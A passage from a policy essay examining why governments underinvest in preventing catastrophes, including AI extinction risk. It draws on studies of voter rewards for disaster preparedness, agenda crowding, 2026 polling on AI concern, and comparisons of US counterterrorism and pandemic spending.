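Elected leaders also answer to voters who behave more like the experimental subjects than like analysts. Sunstein expected frightened voters to demand regulation even of very unlikely harms, and leaders to supply it. By the same reasoning, voters would demand little protection from a danger that most of them put at zero. A minister who believed the analysts' figures would be asking the public to pay for protection against extinction, when three quarters of Roy Morgan's respondents said that AI presents no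 such risk in the next 20 years.

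## Election returns and survey experiments on preparing for disasters

Thousands of floods, storms and fires provide evidence on whether voters reward politicians for protecting them. Governments spend on preparedness to limit harm before a disaster, and on relief to help victims afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Later surveys found that people want preparedness at least as much as relief, so the problem may be that voters don't notice preparedness or that politicians misjudge what voters want.

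### County votes from 1988 to 2004

Healy and Malhotra studied five presidential elections in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They added up federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. The table gives the national totals per person, in 2008 dollars.

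| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness per $1 of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

(The preparedness figures leave out grants to fire departments, which grew after the attacks of September 2001 and went mostly towards terrorism. With them, the 2004 figure is $3.55.)

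Places that flood often may differ politically from places that don't, so a simple comparison between counties would mislead. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, using an equation of this form:

incumbent party's vote share = county's usual level + national swing + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × party's previous share

Damage, relief and preparedness enter as logarithms of dollars per person (plus one), so the equation concerns proportional changes. A positive β₂ means the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more relief than usual, after adjusting for damage and the party's national performance.

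The estimated coefficient on relief spending, β₂, was 0.454. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness spending was −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Governors and senators don't seem to have gained from federal preparedness money either, though the results for senators were imprecise.

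The relief result could partly reflect favouritism. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party in the previous election. Controlling for that vote accounts for some of this, but presidents may also have sent money to places where their support was already growing.

The preparedness result is not very conclusive because the budgets were so small. At the favourable end of the 95% margin of error, β₃ is about 0.07. Adding $1 per person to the 2000 budget would then have cost $291 million and won about 22,000 votes, at $13,000 each, which is half the price of a vote won through relief. Healy and Malhotra's best estimate is still no gain, but their data are also consistent with a small gain that a president might have found worthwhile.

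Healy and Malhotra also looked for the reason voters didn't reward preparedness spending. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief paid to local governments for work such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, voters may have been rewarding direct payments, whatever they thought of preparedness. Short memories don't explain the pattern, because spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better with voters than the rest, so the problem isn't just that a successor gets the credit. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage and couldn't test whether voters had heard about the projects.

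### How a dollar of preparedness came to be worth $15

To estimate the value of preparedness, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two four-year election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle, a saving of about $49.4 million given average damage of $47 billion per cycle. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37.

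Flood defences keep working after the first four years, but they wear out. Healy and Malhotra assumed that defences lose 6% of their effectiveness a year (26% over a cycle), and they discounted later savings at 4% a year (17% over a cycle). The benefit over all future cycles is then

$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1)

which comes to a little over $15. On this estimate, the additional $291 million in 2000 would have left the country about $4 billion better off.

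The figure is uncertain, since the 95% margin of error on the 0.105 allows anything from roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and governments probably do the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would save less. On the other hand, the damage estimates cover property and crops but not deaths. Even $3 would be a good return, so the case that the United States spent too little doesn't depend on the exact number.

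### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* objects that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not preferences. It reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust the government also put prevention first. A follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, had similar results.

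The researchers then asked people whether they would re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters suspect that prevention spending serves private interests, but few respondents thought the risk of corruption was a strong reason to prefer relief.

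No respondent had to pay the tax, and no opponent was attacking the governor for it. Ballot measures are a harder test because voters are agreeing to spend real money. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put on general election ballots, or 82%, compared with 75% for such referendums on all subjects. With only eleven cases, the difference means little, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster.

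Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Respondents given no extra information allocated an average of $44 million to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, preparedness received about 6% of federal spending on the two.

People who had lived through a disaster gave no more to preparedness than other people did. This held whether Bechtel and Mannino measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by county records of injuries and damage. More patient people gave slightly more. These are correlations, and the personal accounts covered ten years, so they could easily miss a brief surge of concern. Concern surged briefly in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By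 mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern.

Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated about $5 million more to preparedness, a small increase given the savings described. In a second experiment, people considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised support by less than five points on a scale of about a hundred. People favoured preparedness in general, but they paid little attention to how its cost compared with the damage it would prevent.

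Voters also don't seem especially selfish about when a policy's benefits arrive. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between policies that would save lives at different dates. Respondents preferred earlier benefits, and those aged 55 and over were 32 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits would arrive in 100 years instead of 10. But support didn't drop sharply for benefits that would arrive after the respondent's own death, and the number of lives saved mattered more than the date. In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) attributed much of citizens' preference for early benefits to uncertainty about the long term. A government could reduce some of that uncertainty by making its promises more credible.

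### Whether politicians misjudge the voters

The election returns and the surveys are consistent if voters want preparedness but rarely notice it. In the experiment about a governor, the researchers told people exactly what he or she had spent. In a real election, few voters know what their county received for flood planning, while a farmer who gets a relief cheque knows about it at once.

Healy and Malhotra found suggestive evidence that visible preparedness can win votes. In the late 1990s, Project Impact, a federal emergency agency programme, gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. They cautioned that the communities may have differed from other places in other ways.

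Politicians may also underestimate public demand for preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on their work, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, and that legislators are more willing to fund relief than preparedness.

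Those legislators may be right that preparedness doesn't win votes, even though they are wrong about what voters want. If voters don't notice preparedness, a legislator who funds it gains no votes, however popular it is in surveys. Showing legislators the surveys would therefore help only if they also publicised their work on preparedness.

Beliefs about voters seem to affect politicians' choices. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada what they would do about a failing bridge. They could patch it within months to keep it open for another ten years, or spend five years building a new one that would last at least 60. Most chose the new bridge, but support for it fell by about 12 percentage points when the researchers described the traffic jams and residents' frustration more vividly.

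Politicians who thought voters focus on the long term were 16 points more likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the short term. But politicians may have assumed that voters were as patient as they were themselves, in which case the belief didn't cause the choice. Pessimism about voters is common. Of the Canadian politicians, 48% leaned towards thinking that voters focus on the short term and 35% towards the long term. Jack Lucas, who also worked on a later study of politicians in several countries, described a similar outlook on Not Another Politics Podcast as "a view of voters who are focused on the short term".

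Politicians' fear of voters also has some basis. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their district. The change lasted and was associated with a loss of votes at later elections. It occurred mainly among members with safe seats, who could lose votes and still win. Environmental regulation divides Americans more than flood defences do, so the finding does not prove that voters punish prevention in general. But it suggests that some legislators learn from a disaster and then hold back because of the next election.

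### Politicians' own patience

Legislators studied in Belgium, Canada and Israel were not noticeably less patient than ordinary citizens, which weakens the idea that leaders neglect prevention because impatient people go into politics. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave both groups the same decision problems, including one that measured how large a future investment had to be before people would wait two years for it. The average was 14.3 for legislators and 14.6 for citizens on the experiment's scale, according to the study's supporting materials. Legislators averaged 14.7 when the problem mentioned an election and 14.0 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

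Legislators were at least as prone as citizens to other errors. In one problem, participants chose between a certain result and a gamble in response to a disease outbreak. When the wording emphasised gains, 41% of legislators and 36% of citizens gambled, compared with 80% and 71% when it emphasised losses. In another problem, 84% of legislators voted to put more money into a loan programme that had fallen short of its target, compared with 71% of citizens. If leaders treat AI policy the same way, the wording of a briefing could affect their decision, and they might be slow to abandon a failing strategy.

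The Canadian study also tested whether politicians become more short-sighted as an election approaches, and found no clear relation between the time left before the next vote and their choice between the patch and the new bridge. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the electoral explanation. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may have felt little pressure. The new bridge would also have opened after the next election in every case, so the study couldn't show how politicians choose when a benefit arrives just in time for the vote. Voters can also eventually see and use a bridge, whereas successful prevention may produce nothing visible.

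### Whether authoritarian governments plan further ahead

If elections made governments neglect prevention, we would expect countries without competitive elections to prepare better. Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper tested part of this idea in 2011 by comparing earthquake deaths across countries. Governments can prevent many of these deaths by enforcing building codes, but enforcement is expensive and may not save lives for decades.

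The study found that fewer people died in countries where earthquakes are more common, after allowing for each earthquake's strength and location. Governments there have more to gain from strict building codes. Poor countries and corrupt governments responded less to the danger. Young democracies responded less than old ones, and autocracies with weakly organised ruling parties responded less than those with strong ones.

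The absence of elections therefore doesn't by itself make a government far-sighted. Old democracies and regimes with strong ruling parties may both have organisations that expect to outlast the current leader and have a reputation to protect. China's Communist Party is such an organisation, so the results are compatible with the view that China plans ahead. But they don't show that it plans further ahead than an old democracy, because the comparisons were within each type of regime. Keefer and his colleagues also inferred prevention from death tolls, which depend on rescue and medical care as well as on building codes.

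Censorship may be a disadvantage for authoritarian governments. Healy and Malhotra cite a study by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that politicians in India respond more vigorously to crises where the media are more active. But that evidence is about responding to crises, not preparing for them.

### From floods to AI

American voters often experience natural disasters. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's cases, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more of damage in the county during the three years before the election. Even so, voters did not detectably reward preparedness. They have no such experience of AI catastrophe, so they are even less likely to notice and reward a government that prevents one. The earthquake results are consistent with this, since governments protected people best against dangers that kept returning.

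The $15 return doesn't carry over to AI, which has no comparable record of spending and later damage. Bechtel and Mannino could say how much preparing for Katrina would have saved, but a government can't tell voters how much AI safety spending saves.

Politicians also have less incentive to favour relief over prevention in the case of AI. A president who neglects levees can still win votes by sending cheques after a flood, but no relief is possible after human extinction. A government could still compensate the victims of smaller AI disasters, so the incentive to wait remains for those.

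Healy and Malhotra's method also can't measure how voters would respond to a national programme. It subtracts the national swing at each election, so it detects only rewards that differ from county to county. If voters everywhere had given a president equal credit for preparing the country well, the method would have subtracted that credit as part of the swing. AI safety spending would protect every county at once, so county returns are poor evidence that it would win no votes.

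Much of what governments could do about AI is regulation rather than spending, so the votes that members of Congress lost after hurricanes are a more worrying precedent than voters' failure to reward flood defences. Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the 2021 survey, is more optimistic. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he tells officials that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain that it will avert catastrophic losses. For AI, officials would find it particularly hard to show that the spending isn't wasteful.

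## Polls and experiments on competition for attention

Even a popular and affordable safety programme needs time from ministers and legislators, who can handle only a few major issues at once. If a war or a jump in prices always takes up that time, a government may never decide anything about AI catastrophe. This can happen even if nobody discounts too steeply or misjudges a probability.

### How issues reach the agenda

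The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have studied decades of American lawmaking and budgets. In their account, specialised bodies such as congressional committees and agencies work on many issues in parallel, while top leaders take issues more or less one at a time. Routine work continues without the leaders, but major policy changes usually need them. In line with this, spending on most programmes barely moves from one year to the next and occasionally jumps, with fewer moderate changes than if governments adjusted steadily to new information.

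A shortage of time works differently from a shortage of money. If a cabinet can make ten major decisions a year and AI catastrophe ranks twelfth, the issue gets no time. Ministers' concern about it could double without affecting policy, unless that moved it into the top ten.

Governments deal with crises first because crises have deadlines. The testing programme in the earlier example had an expected benefit of $1 trillion. If the risk is spread evenly over 75 years and each month of delay loses that month's share of the benefit, the loss is about $1.1 billion a month. A minister facing a strike that costs $3 billion a month would be right to settle the strike first. But there may be another crisis the month after, and if ministers postponed the programme every month for 75 years, the whole $1 trillion would be lost even if each delay was sensible.

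In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and interest declines. After that the issue gets only brief bursts of attention. Downs thought this was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI catastrophe has hurt nobody so far, and it would come from a technology that many people find useful, though it may hold an audience better than most issues. Downs also noticed that organisations created during the alarm often outlive it, so even a short burst of attention can matter if a government sets one up before interest fades.

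### Whether people have a finite pool of worry

Crowding out would be stronger if immediate problems also made people less afraid of distant ones. The psychologist Elke Weber and others have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for the rest. An early study fitted this idea, finding that as farmers in Argentina became more worried about the climate, they became less worried about politics, although the political risks hadn't changed.

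Covid-19 allowed a much larger test, because it frightened whole populations while the threat from climate change stayed about the same. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19. But Liam Beiser-McGrath, using other British panel data, found a decline in climate and environmental concern, which fits the hypothesis.

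The evidence better supports a limit on attention than a limit on worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people posted less about climate change on Twitter when Covid-19 cases and deaths rose. Matthew Sisco and colleagues used surveys in the United States, Italy and China and social media data to examine worry and attention separately. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic grew, but people who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other.

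Researchers had already disagreed about why Americans' concern about climate change fell during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal blamed unemployment. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, who followed the same people over time, found little connection between people's concern and their own economic troubles, and thought politicians' changing messages explained the fall better.

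A loss of public attention may be enough to push a problem off a government's agenda. Voters who are as worried as ever but have stopped talking about a problem put little pressure on legislators.

### Does talk of extinction displace present harms, or the reverse?

In AI policy, the better-known complaint about crowding out is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing to people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They describe critics' view that the subject takes up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that would be better spent on problems such as the market power of big technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking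 about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The critics have a reasonable point about institutions. If a regulator's 50 staff all work on hypothetical systems, nobody is left to investigate a biased hiring tool. But attention to present harms can also displace work on catastrophic risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee accepted that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. However, a government that followed its advice would deal with present harms first, and it might never get to catastrophic risks because there will always be present harms.

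*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction is what distracts people from AI's present harms. One version of the complaint is that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction.

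Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, about 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

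The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Only the second experiment produced a result that supported the critics. The headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

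This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how governments allocate funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A person can rate every danger as serious, but a committee has limited time, so the hours it spends on one danger leave fewer for the others.

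Hoes and Gilardi tested whether worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms, but it is the reverse effect that might explain neglect of AI catastrophe. If worry were a fixed quantity, crowding out should happen in both directions, so their result counts somewhat against the idea that present harms use up people's worry about extinction. The inference is weak, though, because worry about present harms is larger and more familiar, and could crowd out worry about extinction even if the reverse doesn't happen. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so someone could test this directly using the group that read about immediate harms.

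### Worry and votes in autumn 2026

Two American polls in September 2026 found widespread concern about AI catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late in the month, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the other poll, in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

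Far fewer people treat AI as a deciding issue when they vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey of 1,119 adults, who could name as many important issues as they liked. It was run by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports an April survey in which senior congressional staff were asked to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters.

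| Issue | Adults who called it one of the most important to their vote (October) | Senior staff who put it in voters' top three (April) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | 74% |
| Cost of living | 84% | 93% |
| Health care | 69% | 37% |
| Iran war (for staff, national security and foreign policy) | 64% | 23% |
| AI (for staff, AI and data centres) | 35% | 6% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since the staff were guessing about other people and answered six months earlier. Still, much of the difference probably comes from the limit of three choices. Inflation and the economy made up more than half of the staff's choices, which left little room for other issues. Legislators also have limited time, so the choice they face is more like the staff's question than the voters'.

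Even 35% overstates how many people vote on AI catastrophe, because the figure includes anyone who cares about AI for other reasons, such as jobs. In a Gallup poll that EconoTimes also reports, 30% of registered voters called a separate issue, the construction of data centres, extremely important to their vote. Other surveys before the November midterm elections found a similar ranking of the top issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important. *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (YouGov, 2026) reported that inflation had been the top issue for four years and mattered more in October than ever.

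So most Americans fear that AI could threaten human survival, but most of them vote on other issues. Crowding out predicts this pattern, which also agrees with the earlier studies of how people rank extinction against other problems. Rounding to zero fits the pattern badly, since few people who treated the risk as zero would tell a pollster they were very concerned about it. However, expressing concern to a pollster takes little effort, and some of the 73% may not have thought about the risk before being asked.

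### The surge of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The resignation was the sort of dramatic event that begins the alarmed stage of Downs's cycle, although it involved no disaster or victims. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid rise in concern in a poll taken on 18–21 September.

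Some public interest remained by the election. In early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). At the end of the month, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether concern had peaked and begun to fall, and a few weeks is too short to judge Downs's theory.

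Answers to one Quinnipiac question suggest that the surge didn't change people's general view of AI. In late September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. Gallup (2026) had also found little net change since 2023 in a poll before the surge. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

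Fear of extinction has grown over a longer period, mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports later figures of 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same inflation and war, so competition from those problems can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Party loyalty is a likelier reason, as Mildenberger and Leiserowitz concluded about concern over climate change. If so, an end to the immediate crises wouldn't necessarily put AI catastrophe on a conservative government's agenda.

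### African governments and immediate needs

If urgent problems draw attention away from distant ones, the effect should be easiest to see where the urgent problems are worst. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union's own. Every strategy put a high emphasis on economic development. Six of the thirteen national strategies put a low emphasis on safety, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's put a high emphasis on it. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, reflected these priorities when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

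When the documents discussed safety, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of the dangers from more capable systems, such as extreme concentrations of power or AI that pursues goals contrary to human welfare. They suggest that present harms get more attention because they have identifiable victims who put pressure on politicians, and because officials already know how to write regulations for them. Here, attention to present harms seems to crowd out attention to catastrophe within AI policy, the opposite of what critics of extinction talk fear.

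Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce resources partly explain the emphasis on development. But they argue that several of AI's harms have already reached Africa, so governments aren't simply putting off a distant problem, and that technology companies encourage optimism about AI. Their ratings of the strategies' emphasis on safety also don't closely follow wealth. Egypt is much richer per person than Rwanda or Ethiopia, but they rated its emphasis low and that of the other two medium-to-high.

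African governments also have less power over the danger than the US or Chinese governments. The continent accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, so a Zambian minister could take AI catastrophe very seriously and still decide that the ministry's time was better spent building power stations. The study has no comparison group of rich countries, and it measures what governments wrote and said about AI, which may differ from what they funded. It therefore can't distinguish crowding out from a reasonable belief that somebody else will have to prevent the catastrophe.

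## Spending on terrorism compared with spending on pandemics

To find out why a government neglects a danger, it is better to compare two dangers it has faced than to compare rich and poor countries, which differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Since 2001 the United States has had to prepare for both terrorism and pandemics, with the same voters, legislature and official discount rates. It has spent many times more on terrorism, although pandemics kill far more people.

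### The bill for homeland security

Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculated in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* that US domestic counterterrorism spending rose from about $25 billion a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to about $100 billion a decade later, in 2010 dollars. Federal agencies received $50 billion of the extra $75 billion, intelligence work $15 billion, and state and local governments $10 billion. The total excludes foreign wars, costs to private companies and the time passengers lose in airport queues. Chicago Policy Review's *The Billion Dollar Question* (2014) cites Congressional Budget Office figures rising from $7.2 billion in 1998 to $88.1 billion in 2005, an increase of similar size.

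Nobody knows how many attacks the money prevented, so Mueller and Stewart worked backwards and asked how many it would have to prevent to pay for itself. The spending breaks even when the number of attacks a year that would happen with no security at all reaches

yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They assumed that the older measures and a more watchful public removed 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50%. They put the loss from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and disrupted the city for days, at about $500 million. Under their formula, the new spending would have to stop 150 of 300 such attacks a year to justify its cost. It would have to stop 15 a year if the attacks were like the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 commuters, and about one every three years if they were as bad as September 11, at $200 billion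 each.

In the twelve years after September 11, 54 Islamist terrorist plots and attacks came to light in the United States, and the attackers killed 19 people. Later attacks, including one that killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, raised the toll but fell far short of 150 Boston bombings a year.

The break-even number depends heavily on guesses. Mueller and Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) had put it at 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010. The same formula gives that figure if each attack costs $100 million and the spending removes 45% of the risk. Both numbers are implausibly high.

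Some counterterrorism spending passes a cost-benefit test. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, and if that removed 90% of the risk, preventing one attack like September 11 every 60 years would cover the cost. Mueller and Stewart also thought hardened cockpit doors were worth the money. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work but seemed to add almost nothing to safety.

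### Pandemic budgets and expected losses

Pandemic spending is harder to count, because no federal office keeps a total. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that the government would spend $12.9 billion in the 2017 fiscal year on defence against every kind of health emergency, including chemical and nuclear attacks. About 10% ($1.3 billion) was specifically for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. More than half was for general preparedness, such as laboratories and hospital planning. If all the general preparedness money is also counted as pandemic spending, the total is about $8 billion.

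To estimate what a pandemic might cost, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, borrowed a method from insurers. They estimated the yearly chance, r(s), that an influenza pandemic would kill more than s people in every 10,000. Adding up that chance over every level of severity gives the expected deaths per year:

expected severity = ∫ r(s) ds

Fan and colleagues estimated that pandemic influenza kills an average of about 0.98 people per 10,000 each year, or 720,000 in a world of 7.35 billion. Severe pandemics like that of 1918 accounted for 0.93 of the 0.98, and in most years nobody dies of pandemic influenza. They valued the expected loss at $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income, but described their estimates as relatively crude, partly because pandemics are so rare.

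High-income countries accounted for 28,000 of the expected deaths, and the American share, by population, is about 7,500. An older estimate is similar. Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda (1999), in *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States*, expected the next pandemic to kill between 89,000 and 207,000 Americans. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, about one every 30 years, so this averages 3,000 to 7,000 deaths a year.

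After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, an international commission recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide on pandemic preparedness, or 65 cents per person, in the National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016). Up to $3.4 billion would go to public health in low- and middle-income countries and $1 billion to research, according to the National Academies' *Future pandemics pose massive risks to human lives, global economic security* (2016). The commission expected pandemics to cost the world economy more than $60 billion a year on average, not counting the value of lives lost. The programme would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5% of that loss, or 0.9% of the $500 billion loss that Fan and colleagues estimated.

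Losses from Covid-19 then far exceeded the expected loss in an average year. *Global health 2050* puts American deaths between January 2020 and May 2023 at 14% above normal, which implies about 1.3 million extra deaths. It values the loss of welfare at 42% of a year's national income in the United States and 39% worldwide. The American loss, roughly $9 trillion, equals 2,000 years of spending on the commission's worldwide programme.

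### Spending per expected death

In the table, the lower terrorism death rate is the average for the twelve years after September 11, and the higher one adds the nearly 3,000 deaths of that day to the same period. The higher pandemic figure treats Covid-19 as a once-in-a-century event.

| Risk and budget | Spending a year | Expected deaths a year | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism in the US, spending added since 2001 (Mueller and Stewart) | $75 billion | 1.6 to 250 | $300 million to $47 billion |
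| Pandemics in the US, dedicated programmes (Watson and Watson; deaths from Meltzer and colleagues and *Global health 2050*) | $1.3 billion | 3,000 to 13,000 | $100,000 to $430,000 |
| Pandemics in the US, with all general preparedness | $8 billion | 3,000 to 13,000 | $0.6 million to $2.7 million |
| Pandemics worldwide, extra spending proposed in 2016 (National Academy of Medicine; deaths from Fan and colleagues) | $4.5 billion | 720,000 | $6,250 |

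Even at its narrowest, the American gap is more than a hundredfold. But the last column doesn't measure value for money, because the terrorism deaths are those that happened despite the spending. By that measure, a programme that stopped every attack would look infinitely wasteful.

Comparing spending with the expected economic loss avoids some of this difficulty. If an attack like September 11 would have happened every twelve years without the extra money, the expected loss was about $17 billion a year. The government added more than four times that amount to prevent such attacks. For pandemics, Fan and colleagues estimate the expected loss at 0.3% of income in rich countries, which comes to about $55 billion a year for the United States. Even on the generous count, the government spent about a seventh of that on pandemics.

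### Adding nuclear and biological attacks

Averages based on past attacks leave out the worst attacks terrorists might carry out. An atomic bomb at Grand Central Station in New York might cost $5 trillion. On Mueller and Stewart's assumptions, the $75 billion would be worth spending if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 33 years. They thought this very unlikely, but someone who put the probability at 3% a year could accept their method and reach the opposite conclusion.

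If such a bomb would kill half a million people, a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds 500 expected deaths and lowers the table's terrorism figure from $300 million per death to about $100 million. A chance of one in a hundred lowers it to $14 million. It would fall to the highest pandemic figure, $2.7 million, only if the chance were about 5.5% a year, which means even odds of a nuclear attack within twelve years.

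Fear of a nuclear bomb is a reason to pay for defences against nuclear bombs, but most of the $75 billion went on other things. About 20% of the health security budget that Watson and Watson examined, or $2.6 billion, was for radiological and nuclear threats. If that spending halved a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of the Grand Central attack, the benefit would roughly equal the cost, but this would not justify spending on body scanners.

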